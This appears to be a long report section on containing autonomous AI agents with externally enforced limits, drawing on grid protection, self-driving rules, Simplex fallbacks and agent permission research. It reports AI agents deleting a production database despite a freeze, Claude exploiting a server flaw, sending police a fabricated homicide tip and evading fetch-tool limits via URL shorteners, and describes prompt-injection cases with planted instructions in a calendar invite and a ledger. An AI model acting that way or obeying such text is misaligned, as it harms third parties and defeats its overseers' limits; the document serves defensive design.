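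The best measured case of security work without people is the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and the rules prohibited human help during the final round. According to Ghanem, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws planted by the organizers (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 a task.

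These figures are unusually trustworthy because the organizers planted the flaws and knew the right answers. The results support letting agents search code and propose repairs without supervision. They give much weaker support for letting agents install those repairs on running systems, because almost a third of the flaws found had no accepted patch, and a bad patch in the contest did not take anyone's service offline.

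The contest also did not test the kind of decision for which Ghanem proposes envelopes. A person can check a flaw found in source code before anyone acts on it, but disconnecting a server that is leaking data can't wait for that check, and a false alarm interrupts real work. Measuring how well an agent makes that decision would require counting its false operations on a live or realistic network, as utilities do for relays.

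### The database deletion

In the 2025 database deletion described at the start of this report, nothing enforced the freeze on changes, so the coding agent could still access and delete the production database.

An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but a long run gives the agent many chances to disobey. An agent that violates a freeze in one of every 10,000 actions would have about a 26% chance of violating it at least once over the 3,000 actions of the 25-hour run imagined earlier. If the freeze had instead removed the agent's permission to change the database, the same command would have produced an error message.

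The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. As Ghanem notes, the agent could not undo the deletion, so recovery depended on a backup outside its control. The vendor's chief executive said the deletion "should never be possible", and the company changed the platform instead of writing a firmer instruction.

Luo and Leon-Garcia describe a similar shift among other developers, from guidance in an agent's prompt to limits enforced by separate software. One of their examples is NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs an agent in a sandbox and restricts its access to files, credentials and networks.

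### Claude on other people's websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites and servers during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
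- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. However, Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company did not say how many incidents it found, how many records it reviewed or in what share of runs the behavior occurred. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate anything like a misoperation rate from the report.

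The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

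This differs from the database deletion because Claude did not clearly break an instruction. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred it from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. The list did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Most people would understand that inventing evidence in a murder case was also forbidden, but a list of prohibitions permits whatever its author didn't think of. A browser tool that could submit forms only on approved sites would have stopped the tip, even though nobody had foreseen a police form.

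Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Most of the cases in Anthropic's report were found in a review of old transcripts that began in July and at first focused on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic could have stopped a real-time action like this one only by running a check before Claude submitted the form.

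Most of the other behavior was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The same trait can be harmless and even useful. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, leaving the computer, and returning to find the agent opening browser windows to examine the page. Willison hadn't told it to use a browser and hadn't thought it could control one in that way. A user who had listed the agent's possible actions beforehand would have missed this one.

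Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But Anthropic adds that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers. That is also a good reason for limits that don't depend on how someone words a request.

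Software limits can also fail. In the URL-shortening cases, the fetching tool had built-in limits, and Claude got around them by using a different service. A limit can exist only in the instructions without anyone realizing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

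Anthropic responded to the October findings by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Rijo reports that the company's new tools blocked every case in the report. This test was necessary but easy, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. An agent that looks for ways around a restriction may find one that those cases don't include.

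## Setting the limits of an envelope for an AI agent

An organization that wants an AI agent to act without asking has to choose which actions to allow, set limits on each one, and make sure the agent can't exceed them. Ghanem's framework helps mostly with choosing the actions.

### Five criteria and a rule

Ghanem rates each kind of action on five criteria:

- *Consequence* is how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
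- *Reversibility* is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important criterion, because undoing an error turns it into a cost.
- *Time-criticality* is high when the decision window is too short for a competent person to review the action.
- *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the acting model can check the action. Deterministic tools and proofs score highest. An AI checker counts only if its measured coincident-failure ratio with the acting model is close to 1.
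- *Adversarial exposure* is high if an attacker can shape the information behind the action, or if the action changes the defenses themselves, for instance by altering a detection threshold.

A rule then turns the ratings into the highest level of autonomy allowed:

| Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | High reversibility, low consequence, high verifiability and low exposure |
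| L3, inside an envelope | High time-criticality, plus high reversibility or high verifiability; or all but one of the L4 conditions |
| L2, approval of each action | High consequence or low reversibility, with enough time for informed review |
| L1, advice only | Low verifiability, plus high consequence or high exposure |
| People only | Changing the requirements or an envelope, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, signing off an incident |

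Ghanem assigns levels to 11 actions without showing how each one scores. The ratings below are a reconstruction for three of them.

| | Removing duplicate alerts | Blocking an address for a limited time | Merging code that changes how users log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | Moderate | High |
| Reversibility | High | High | Low |
| Time-criticality | Low | High | Low |
| Verifiability | High | Partial | Partial |
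| Adversarial exposure | Low | High | Moderate |
| Highest level | L4 | L3 | L2 |

Removing duplicate alerts changes nothing outside the alert queue, so an agent can do it unsupervised. An attacker might still hide a real alert by making it look like a duplicate, so the results are worth auditing. Blocking an address that an attacker is using to guess passwords belongs in an envelope, because the attacker may break into accounts before an analyst has read the alert, and a block is easy to lift. A programmer can remove the login code in seconds, but it gets a low score for reversibility because removing it doesn't undo any break-ins that happened while it was live.

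Where an agent acts can affect the result as much as what it does. Ghanem would let an envelope cover attacks on an isolated copy of a system, but would require approval for each live target.

Under this rule, an action can meet the conditions for more than one level, and Ghanem doesn't say which one applies. For example, blocking an address qualifies for L3, but an attacker can sometimes make hostile traffic come from an innocent address, and there is often no independent way to check the agent's judgment. On that reading, the action has low verifiability and high exposure, so it belongs at L1, where a person makes the decision but would make it too late.

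The rule also lets high verifiability substitute for reversibility, although Ghanem elsewhere calls reversibility the defining property of an action inside the envelope. Load shedding, which nobody can fully undo, would fit the rule but not the definition. An organization that adopts the framework has to resolve both issues itself.

Ghanem describes the article as conceptual and reports no new experiment. The article leaves each organization to decide what counts as "low" or "high", so two companies could both follow the rule and give the same action different levels. It also excludes physical systems, so it can't settle whether an agent should be allowed to take actions like load shedding.

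The "people only" row is stricter than grid practice in one useful way. NERC lets owners change a scheme's set points without a new review, but under Ghanem's rule, only a person can decide to widen an envelope, and the organization records who did.

### Kinds of limit

Automation tends to repeat its mistakes. A post on EngX, the online community of Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, points out that a wrong decision that may not matter once is an incident when applied to 5,000 support tickets. It recommends waiting to deploy an AI system widely until there are limits on what it can access, how much it can change and how fast it can act.

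The table applies seven kinds of limit to an agent that blocks internet addresses. The numbers are invented.

| Limit | Example | Error it contains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may add temporary blocks at one firewall and do nothing else | The wrong kind of action, such as deleting a firewall rule | It blocks the wrong address |
| Amount | One address per command, never a range | A single command that is far too broad | It sends many small commands |
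| Rate | 50 blocks in any 10 minutes | A fast, repeated error | A slower error runs all night |
| Automatic expiry | Each block ends after 15 minutes | An error that nobody notices | The agent renews the block |
| Total budget | 200 blocks a day | An error that continues for hours | Up to 200 blocks are wrong |
| Forbidden targets | Never the payment processor or the staff's remote access | A rare mistake that would do extreme harm | Nobody listed an important address |
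| Tested rollback | One command lifts every block, and staff practice using it | An error that someone has found | Customers have already lost access |

A cap on each action needs to be paired with a total budget. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo for at most $1,500. The agent finds a ticket for $847. Suppose the airline's confirmation gets lost and the agent tries to buy the ticket ten times in all. If the cap applies to each payment, every purchase is allowed and the user pays $8,470. If it applies to the whole task, the second purchase fails because it would bring the total to $1,694.

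Totals are harder to limit when the agent is collecting information, because a counter can add up dollars or blocked addresses but not what someone could infer from a set of documents. An assistant allowed to read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out a private relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that uses an agent's task to limit what information it accumulates. Until such a mechanism exists, the practical way to limit inference is to give the agent fewer data sources.

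The agent's permission should expire, as should its actions. A time limit is a crude way to decide when the permission ends, because a credential may remain valid after the task is finished or run out in the middle. Surapani and colleagues note that a request can be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth, because the user has changed the instructions or the agent has passed the work to others. They suggest limiting how many times an agent can use a permission and ending it when the task ends. But if people have to renew permissions too often, they start granting broad, lasting ones to avoid the prompts.

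Amount limits also let people learn from a small error before it becomes a large one. Ghanem would let software install a patch on a few machines first, provided the patch has passed deterministic tests and the machines automatically return to the old version if something breaks.

### When "reversible" is false

An undo command restores a system's settings, but it may not reverse what happened while they were wrong. If an agent makes a folder public by mistake, someone can make it private again within a minute, but anyone who copied the files still has them. Similarly, customers may read a message before the company deletes it from its server, and a blocked customer may miss a payment deadline before the company lifts the block.

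To find actions that can't be fully undone, an organization can list the people and machines that might notice or rely on an action before someone reverses it. If the list contains only the organization's own machines, reversing the action will probably work. If it includes customers or attackers, part of the effect is likely to be permanent.

Reversing many actions can also take much longer than reversing one. If an agent disconnects 200 servers and staff can restore only one at a time, at five minutes each, the last server comes back after almost 17 hours. A rollback test should therefore reverse the largest number of actions the envelope allows.

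Some actions become reversible if the organization delays their final step. It can hold outgoing email for ten minutes, or keep deleted files for a month before erasing them. EngX similarly separates drafting a message from sending it, and suggests tighter speed limits on payments, deletions and messages to customers because they are hard to undo. But a delay doesn't help with actions that have to take effect at once, which are the ones that most need an envelope.

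### Testing the envelope against a runaway agent

Grid reviewers check whether the system can withstand a remedial action scheme that acts when nothing is wrong. The same test works for an AI agent, and reviewers can apply it without predicting why the agent might fail.

The agent in the table may block 50 addresses in any 10 minutes, and each block expires after 15 minutes. It could misfire continuously, with every block wrong, until someone halts it after 30 minutes and lifts all the blocks. In the worst case, it would use its full allowance at the start and again at 10 and 20 minutes, as soon as the limit permits.

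| Minutes | Active blocks | Address-minutes of wrongful blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 to 15 | 100 | 500 |
| 15 to 20 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 to 25 | 100 | 500 |
| 25 to 30 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

No more than 100 blocks are ever active at once, because any 15-minute period fits within two 10-minute periods. An agent that spread its blocks evenly, at five a minute, would cause about 1,690 address-minutes instead of 2,000.

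Repeating the calculation with one limit changed shows how much each one contributes:

| Change | Worst case in address-minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| The halt stops new blocks but leaves existing ones to expire | 2,250 |
| Blocks don't expire, but the halt lifts them all | 3,000 |
| Nobody halts the agent for eight hours | 35,750 |
| Nobody halts it for eight hours, but it has a budget of 200 blocks a day | 3,000 |

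The rate limit and the expiry time keep the number of active blocks low, but the harm keeps growing while the agent runs. A total budget caps the harm even if nobody is watching. The budget of 200 blocks would not stop the 30-minute misfire, which uses only 150.

If the agent may renew a block when it expires, it can keep up to 75 addresses blocked indefinitely without exceeding its rate limit. The 15-minute expiry therefore protects an individual customer only if a person has to approve every renewal.

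Whether an organization can bear 2,000 address-minutes depends on who is using the addresses. One address might serve a single home, while another might serve a whole office or thousands of a mobile carrier's customers. The company should imagine the agent blocking the 100 addresses that would hurt it most. An attacker may help choose them. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) notes that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer how it interprets a situation. For example, an attacker could send password guesses through a carrier's shared address so that the agent cuts off the carrier's other customers. If blocking an address would be intolerable, it belongs on the list of forbidden targets.

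The company also has to consider what happens if the agent doesn't act. Suppose each address belongs to one customer and each wrongly blocked minute costs $2. A 30-minute misfire then costs $4,000. Now suppose that criminals with stolen passwords attack from 100 addresses for 30 minutes and would do $60,000 of damage if nobody stopped them. The attack amounts to 3,000 address-minutes, and the envelope lets the agent block at most 2,000, so it can prevent about two thirds of the damage, or $40,000. Under the formula from the section on false and missed operations, blocking is worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above:

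4,000 / (4,000 + 40,000) = 9%

If the same attack came from 5,000 addresses, the limits that keep a misfire cheap would also let the agent block only 1.3% of the attack, preventing about $800 of damage. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if the probability of an attack were above 83%.

Grid planners avoid this problem by working out both the least a scheme must do and the most it may do. If the smallest useful response is larger than the largest mistake a company can tolerate, the company should look for a different action. Here it might slow down logins from every address, which inconveniences all customers a little but doesn't depend on choosing the right addresses.

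These costs are guesses, and real ones would be uncertain too. The figure of 2,000 address-minutes is more reliable because it depends only on the limits and the time of the halt. If a misfire of that size would put the company out of business or endanger someone, the envelope is too wide, however unlikely the misfire seems.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

The figure of 2,000 address-minutes holds only if something stops the agent from making a 51st block. An instruction in its prompt can't guarantee that. Surapani and colleagues argue that neither prompts nor safety training can enforce limits, because a model follows them only with some probability, nobody can prove that it will follow them for every input, and they leave no record of whether an action was allowed or refused. Training also rewards measurable proxies for what developers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy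 the proxy without doing what it was meant to encourage. Surapani and colleagues still consider safety training valuable, because a model that proposes fewer forbidden actions leaves fewer for the outside check to catch.

Without an outside check, violations can also go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More*, a 2026 paper on tool-using agents, describes customer-service tools that accept any correctly formatted request. If an agent asks to cancel a booking when company policy forbids it, the tool cancels the booking and reports no error. The paper proposes deterministic gates, which compare each request with the policy before the tool acts.

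Surapani and colleagues work through a case in which such a check succeeds. A user asks an assistant to summarize the week's meetings, but one calendar invitation contains planted text asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant follows the planted text and tries to look up the salary, then to send an email. The software around the assistant doesn't need to recognize the text as an attack. It refuses both requests because the user asked only for a calendar summary and the requests came from untrusted text.

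The result depends on where the organization puts the check:

| Location of the check | What it can tell | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Which tool the agent wants to use, and with what details | Requests that take another route, and often where the details came from |
| In the software that coordinates the agent | The user's task and the source of each request | Requests that bypass this software |
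| At the email service | That the credential is valid and the recipient is outside the company | Whether the user asked for the email |

Checks near the model can use more information about the task, but checks at the service are harder to bypass, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. For the address-blocking agent, the firewall itself should enforce the rate, expiry, budget and forbidden targets, because it can do this without knowing why the agent requested a block. Software closer to the agent can check whether the block makes sense.

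The agent must also have no other way to act. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this the no-bypass rule and makes it a condition of its safety proof. Claude broke this kind of rule when it used URL-shortening services to get around the limits in its web-fetching tool. If the address-blocking agent had a password for the firewall's settings, it could get around the counter.

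### Why retries weaken a check

Wan and colleagues also show that a check can be accurate on each proposal and still fail when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a checker wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions, and the agent proposes a different unsafe action after every refusal. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* proposals gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each proposal, independently of its other decisions, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. The agent doesn't have to be malicious, because many agents normally try again after a refusal. If the checker always makes the same decision about every proposal, the risk stays at 5%. Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. The result matters for products such as Claude Code's auto mode, where the agent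 usually looks for another way to do the job after a refusal.

The remedy is to decide which actions are safe before considering which one the agent would choose. In a well-designed envelope, people fix the set of permitted actions in advance. If there is at most a 5% chance that this set contains anything unsafe, the agent can't raise the risk at that step above 5% by choosing cleverly from the set or by trying again. The safety argument also still holds if the model changes, so the organization doesn't have to redo it after each vendor update.

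The risks at each step still add up. If the permitted set has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an unsafe action at each step, the risk over a run of 3,000 steps could reach 3%. The organization must also add the chance that its original safety analysis was wrong.

A second result from Wan and colleagues limits what any check can do. If two situations look identical to the check but call for opposite decisions, then:

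chance of allowing the unsafe action + chance of refusing the safe one ≥ 1

Suppose a firewall can't distinguish a payroll company's nightly upload from a thief's upload of the same size. If it lets 99% of the payroll uploads through, it also lets 99% of the thefts through. A better threshold can't fix this. Unless the firewall has more information, such as a list of scheduled uploads, the company has to accept either blocked payroll uploads or undetected thefts.

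### Limits that engineers can prove

The limits on the address-blocking agent cap the number of blocks it can make, but not the harm those blocks do. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, drew a similar distinction between provable and heuristic envelopes. A *provable* envelope comes from a full model of how the system behaves, so machine learning can do anything inside it without causing the harm in question. A *heuristic* envelope is simpler but guarantees much less. It is a fixed limit that doesn't depend on such a model, like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which limits how far prices can move.

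Manheim proposed a third kind, the *dynamic* envelope, whose limits people and monitoring software adjust as conditions change. Manheim's example was a system that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might feed it misleading posts until it learned to ban innocent people. The monitoring software could pause the system for human review if the posts changed suddenly, and some types of account would always need human review. People would have time to set the limits because they would not be judging each ban. Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stopgap.

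Manheim's example of a provable envelope was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a rule for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, because road tests can't establish very low accident rates. Showing that a car causes no more than one death in a billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles of tests, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

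For a car following another in the same lane, the rule requires at least this distance:

safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

- **v_r** and **v_f** are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- **ρ** is the rear car's response time.
- **a** is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- **b_r** is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after it responds.
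- **b_f** is the hardest the front car might brake.

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The first two terms are how far the rear car travels before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate distances for two cars traveling at 25 meters per second (90 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second and might accelerate at 0.3 g until then, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. If it brakes at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is:

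12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 meters

While the gap is larger than this, the car's AI may drive in any way within the car's limits. Once the gap is too small, the car has to start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying the model, calls this a "control envelope". In the proof, the car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, it responds as the formula assumes, so it returns to a safe distance or stops without hitting the car in front.

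The proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. On a road so slippery that the rear car might brake at only 0.05 g, the safe distance is 695 meters, provided the front car still has good grip. If the rear car's system doesn't account for the ice, it will keep a distance of 40 meters and classify it as safe. The front car could also stop faster than assumed by hitting a fallen boulder.

More cautious assumptions make the rule less useful. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance would rise from 40.5 to 72.4 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. People still have to choose how much risk to accept, as they do with Ghanem's thresholds, and the mathematics then turns that choice into a distance.

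Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula doesn't cover. The formula compares where the cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the rear car can brake at 1 g but the front car at only 0.3 g. The rear car stops so much sooner that the formula requires no gap. But during the response time, the rear car is still speeding up while the front car slows down, so it needs a gap of 1.4 meters. The original proof had assumed that the front car could brake harder. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula and proposed separate limits for different conditions, such as dry, flat roads and icy hills. The car could still misjudge which conditions it is in.

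Most software agents have no equivalent of braking distance, because no equation relates a blocked address or a deleted file to the harm it causes. Developers can instead prove that an agent follows a written policy. The *Soteria* framework (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent uses any tool, verifying that each step meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every way of carrying it out follows the policy. An AI model helps translate the policy into formal rules, and people check the translation by hand. If they don't notice that a rule is missing, a harmful plan can pass every check.

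### Falling back to a simpler controller

Engineers often can't prove that a complex controller is safe, but they may be able to prove it for a simple one. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a complex controller runs the system most of the time. If the system approaches the edge of its safe range, a monitor gives control to a simple backup.

The envelope's edge has to be far enough from danger for the backup to recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested this with a neural network that balanced a pole on a rotating arm. They calculated the range of positions and speeds from which the backup could steady the pole, and had the monitor switch to the backup before the pole left that range. They also tested a small rover, but its surroundings were too complicated for the same calculation,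 so they used simpler limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. In both cases the backup prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and backup in a separate part of the computer, so that a fault or attack in the AI's part could not disable them. The monitor could also take over when the neural network responded too late. But switching back and forth can make a system unstable, so engineers have to design the return to normal control as carefully as the takeover.

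A Simplex system can give the AI only as much freedom as engineers can prove the backup can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the AI in mobile robots more freedom by choosing among several backups according to the situation. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex approach for systems that include large AI models, because fully verifying them is not yet feasible.

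The approach depends on having a safe state to fall back to. A car can brake, and the Jim Bridger plant can reduce its output to 1,300 megawatts. An office assistant can keep drafting messages but stop sending them, the "safe mode" that EngX recommends. Security software may have no safe state during an attack, since blocking nothing lets the attacker continue and blocking everything shuts down the business. Its best fallback might be a fixed rule, such as slowing all logins, that does a known and tolerable amount of harm. No fallback helps after an action such as permanently erasing data, so the check has to come before the agent acts.

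## What changes when the agent chooses its own actions

The limits in the previous section control how much an AI agent can do, but the agent still chooses its actions within them. A remedial action scheme does not make this choice, whereas an agent defending a network reads the evidence, judges what is happening, and picks one of the responses its owner allows.

Grid engineers can approve a scheme because they know beforehand what it will do. Much of their practice depends on this knowledge, and each part that does needs a substitute when the response isn't fixed.

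### Studying the cases in advance

Planners can simulate the grid because its equipment obeys known equations and because each scheme responds to a short list of events. Even Jim Bridger's unusually complex scheme handles at most 64 events. An agent with 20 tools that takes ten steps can use them in about 10 trillion sequences (20^10), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

Nobody can test all of these, so the best substitute is to test the agent in a realistic copy of its surroundings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assembling all the agents and their infrastructure as the organization will deploy them, then letting them interact over many rounds, because harmful interactions can take time to develop.

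A test copy of a network can mislead the people who build it. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range, a practice network with staged attacks. In some rounds, a fault left the attacking software harmless. The researchers noticed only because they had included a defender that did nothing, and it performed well. Users on the range also switched machines back on after the defending agent had switched them off. Because of a setup mistake, the defenders' data never showed one kind of attack step.

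The do-nothing comparison is easy to run and worth copying. If an agent can't beat doing nothing, either the agent is useless or the test is broken. An organization can also connect the agent to its real network with the actions disabled, and record what the agent would have done. This exposes the agent to real traffic, but can't show how people will react to its actions, such as by switching machines back on.

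### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send messages outside the company. If it has permission to do both, it can read a document and then send it to a stranger without exceeding its permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls this "unsafe composition" and says that ordinary access control misses it because each request is judged alone. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli makes the same point about autonomous military systems, which can string together hundreds of small decisions a minute and may cause harm through the sequence even when every step looks acceptable.

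*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a calendar task where the user had agreed to only a limited total amount of sharing. An agent running on Qwen3-30B, an open model, exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total and refused anything beyond the limit reduced it to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma 4, never overshared, even without a guard.

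A running total works when the limit is an amount. Often the danger is a particular combination of steps, and then permission for a step has to depend on which steps the agent has already taken.

### A three-step example

*The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, Cloudflare, August 2026) bases its proposal on a "Trust Ratchet", which means that an agent's permissions can only shrink during a task. The owner lists events that should reduce them, such as reading protected data, and specifies which permissions each event removes.

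Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It collects a report from the payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. It may also open a support case with the processor when something goes wrong. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.

| Step | Request | Result | What the agent may still do |
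|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | Collect the report, read both ledgers, open a support case, post the summary |
| 1 | Collect the processor's report | Allowed | Read both ledgers, post the summary |
| 2 | Read both ledgers, including the planted note | Allowed | Read both ledgers, post the summary |
| 3 | Attach the account history to a support case | Refused | Read both ledgers, post the summary |

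A fixed permission list would have allowed step 3, because opening support cases was part of the job. Here, software outside the agent withholds the report in step 1 until every component that enforces the limits has confirmed the reduced permissions. The agent therefore never holds protected data while it can send that data out. The summary can't carry the account history either, because its fixed format has no free text.

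The ratchet also blocks legitimate work. If the agent finds a real discrepancy, it can't open a support case, even though it was given permission to do so for that purpose. Someone has to authorize a new task, and if that task receives the protected data, it starts with the same restrictions unless an authorized step first clears the data for release. Silverlock predicts such denials and suggests using them to refine the permissions for later tasks.

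Other leaks remain possible. The ratchet responds only to events that its owner listed. It also resets with each task, so an agent that leaked a little every night might never trigger it. Silverlock has no complete solution for an agent that serves several people. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, an agent that has read them for Alice might reveal them in an answer to Bob. Limiting the agent to what both can see would prevent this but make it less useful to Alice.

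Many systems let old approvals widen what an agent may do, which is the reverse of a ratchet. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tested six model families with histories of up to 64 harmless approvals. The danger came from the authorization software, which turned past approvals into rules for later requests. Longer histories did not systematically make the models themselves attempt more harmful actions. An approval for a single action can also last too long, as in the earlier example of an agent that keeps buying the same flight. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes marking the approval itself as used, so that a fresh credential can't revive it.

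### Harm that no single run reveals

A guard cannot detect some violations even with a full record of what the agent has done in a task. Suppose an assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy times influence what it offers. In Pandey and colleagues' example, the same times are free in two runs, but the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both offers are truthful and permitted, but someone who knows the pattern could learn about the interview.

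Some problems are visible only when two runs are compared, because each run is acceptable on its own. Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard checking one run at a time can't catch these problems without false alarms. They also tested nine AI models on such pairs of runs. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never objected, and the ninth objected about as rarely as it did to harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine identified the problem every time.

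An organization can accept false alarms, compare runs afterwards, or run the agent twice with different hidden details and compare the results before releasing anything. A simpler fix is to withhold the reasons from the part of the agent that writes the offer. That part can't leak the reasons, but it also can't use them helpfully, for example by leaving a gap after a difficult meeting.

### Many agents, each within its limits

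A ratchet or a running total covers only one agent's actions. Agents with different owners can still together cause harm that no single owner's limits will reveal.

The most detailed experiment is the simulated stock market in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Wang and Saxena first asked three AI models to manage 300 shares under various conditions, including an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. Given that report, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Wang and Saxena then filled the market with agents that made the same choices at the same rates.

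The table shows the deepest fall in price, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents. The outside crash is a large sale by someone else, similar in size to the US "flash crash" of 2010.

| Agents in the market | After a fake headline | During an outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Any of the three, with an automatic freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |

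Each of the 400 agents stayed within its own limits and sold 300 shares. The simulated market could have absorbed all 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a fall of only 2.6%. But the orders all arrived within four minutes, the time each agent took to make a decision, and buyers could not keep up.

Making the agents less alike helped only up to a point. When each agent decided on its own schedule, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. With 400 agents split among all three models, the market still crashed in every run. After the fake headline, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started with 200 or 400 agents, because the price fell slowly enough that the average used to trigger the pause fell with it.

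The freeze in the last row stops new orders for ten minutes after an abnormally fast fall, without input from the AI model. In an hour with no shock, it falsely stopped trading an average of 0.6 times with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents. The freeze also has to cover the other agents, because an owner who freezes one account does little to stop the rest.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not average out their mistakes. If *N* agents have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

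(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. Among the seven models tested, the second term was about half the variance of a single model, so even a million agents would remove only about half of that variance. The correlation was higher between more capable models.

That similarity is useful when the models are right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced random ones. But when every AI trader read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary told the traders to use the lower value, so part of the error came from following bad instructions rather than from bad judgment.

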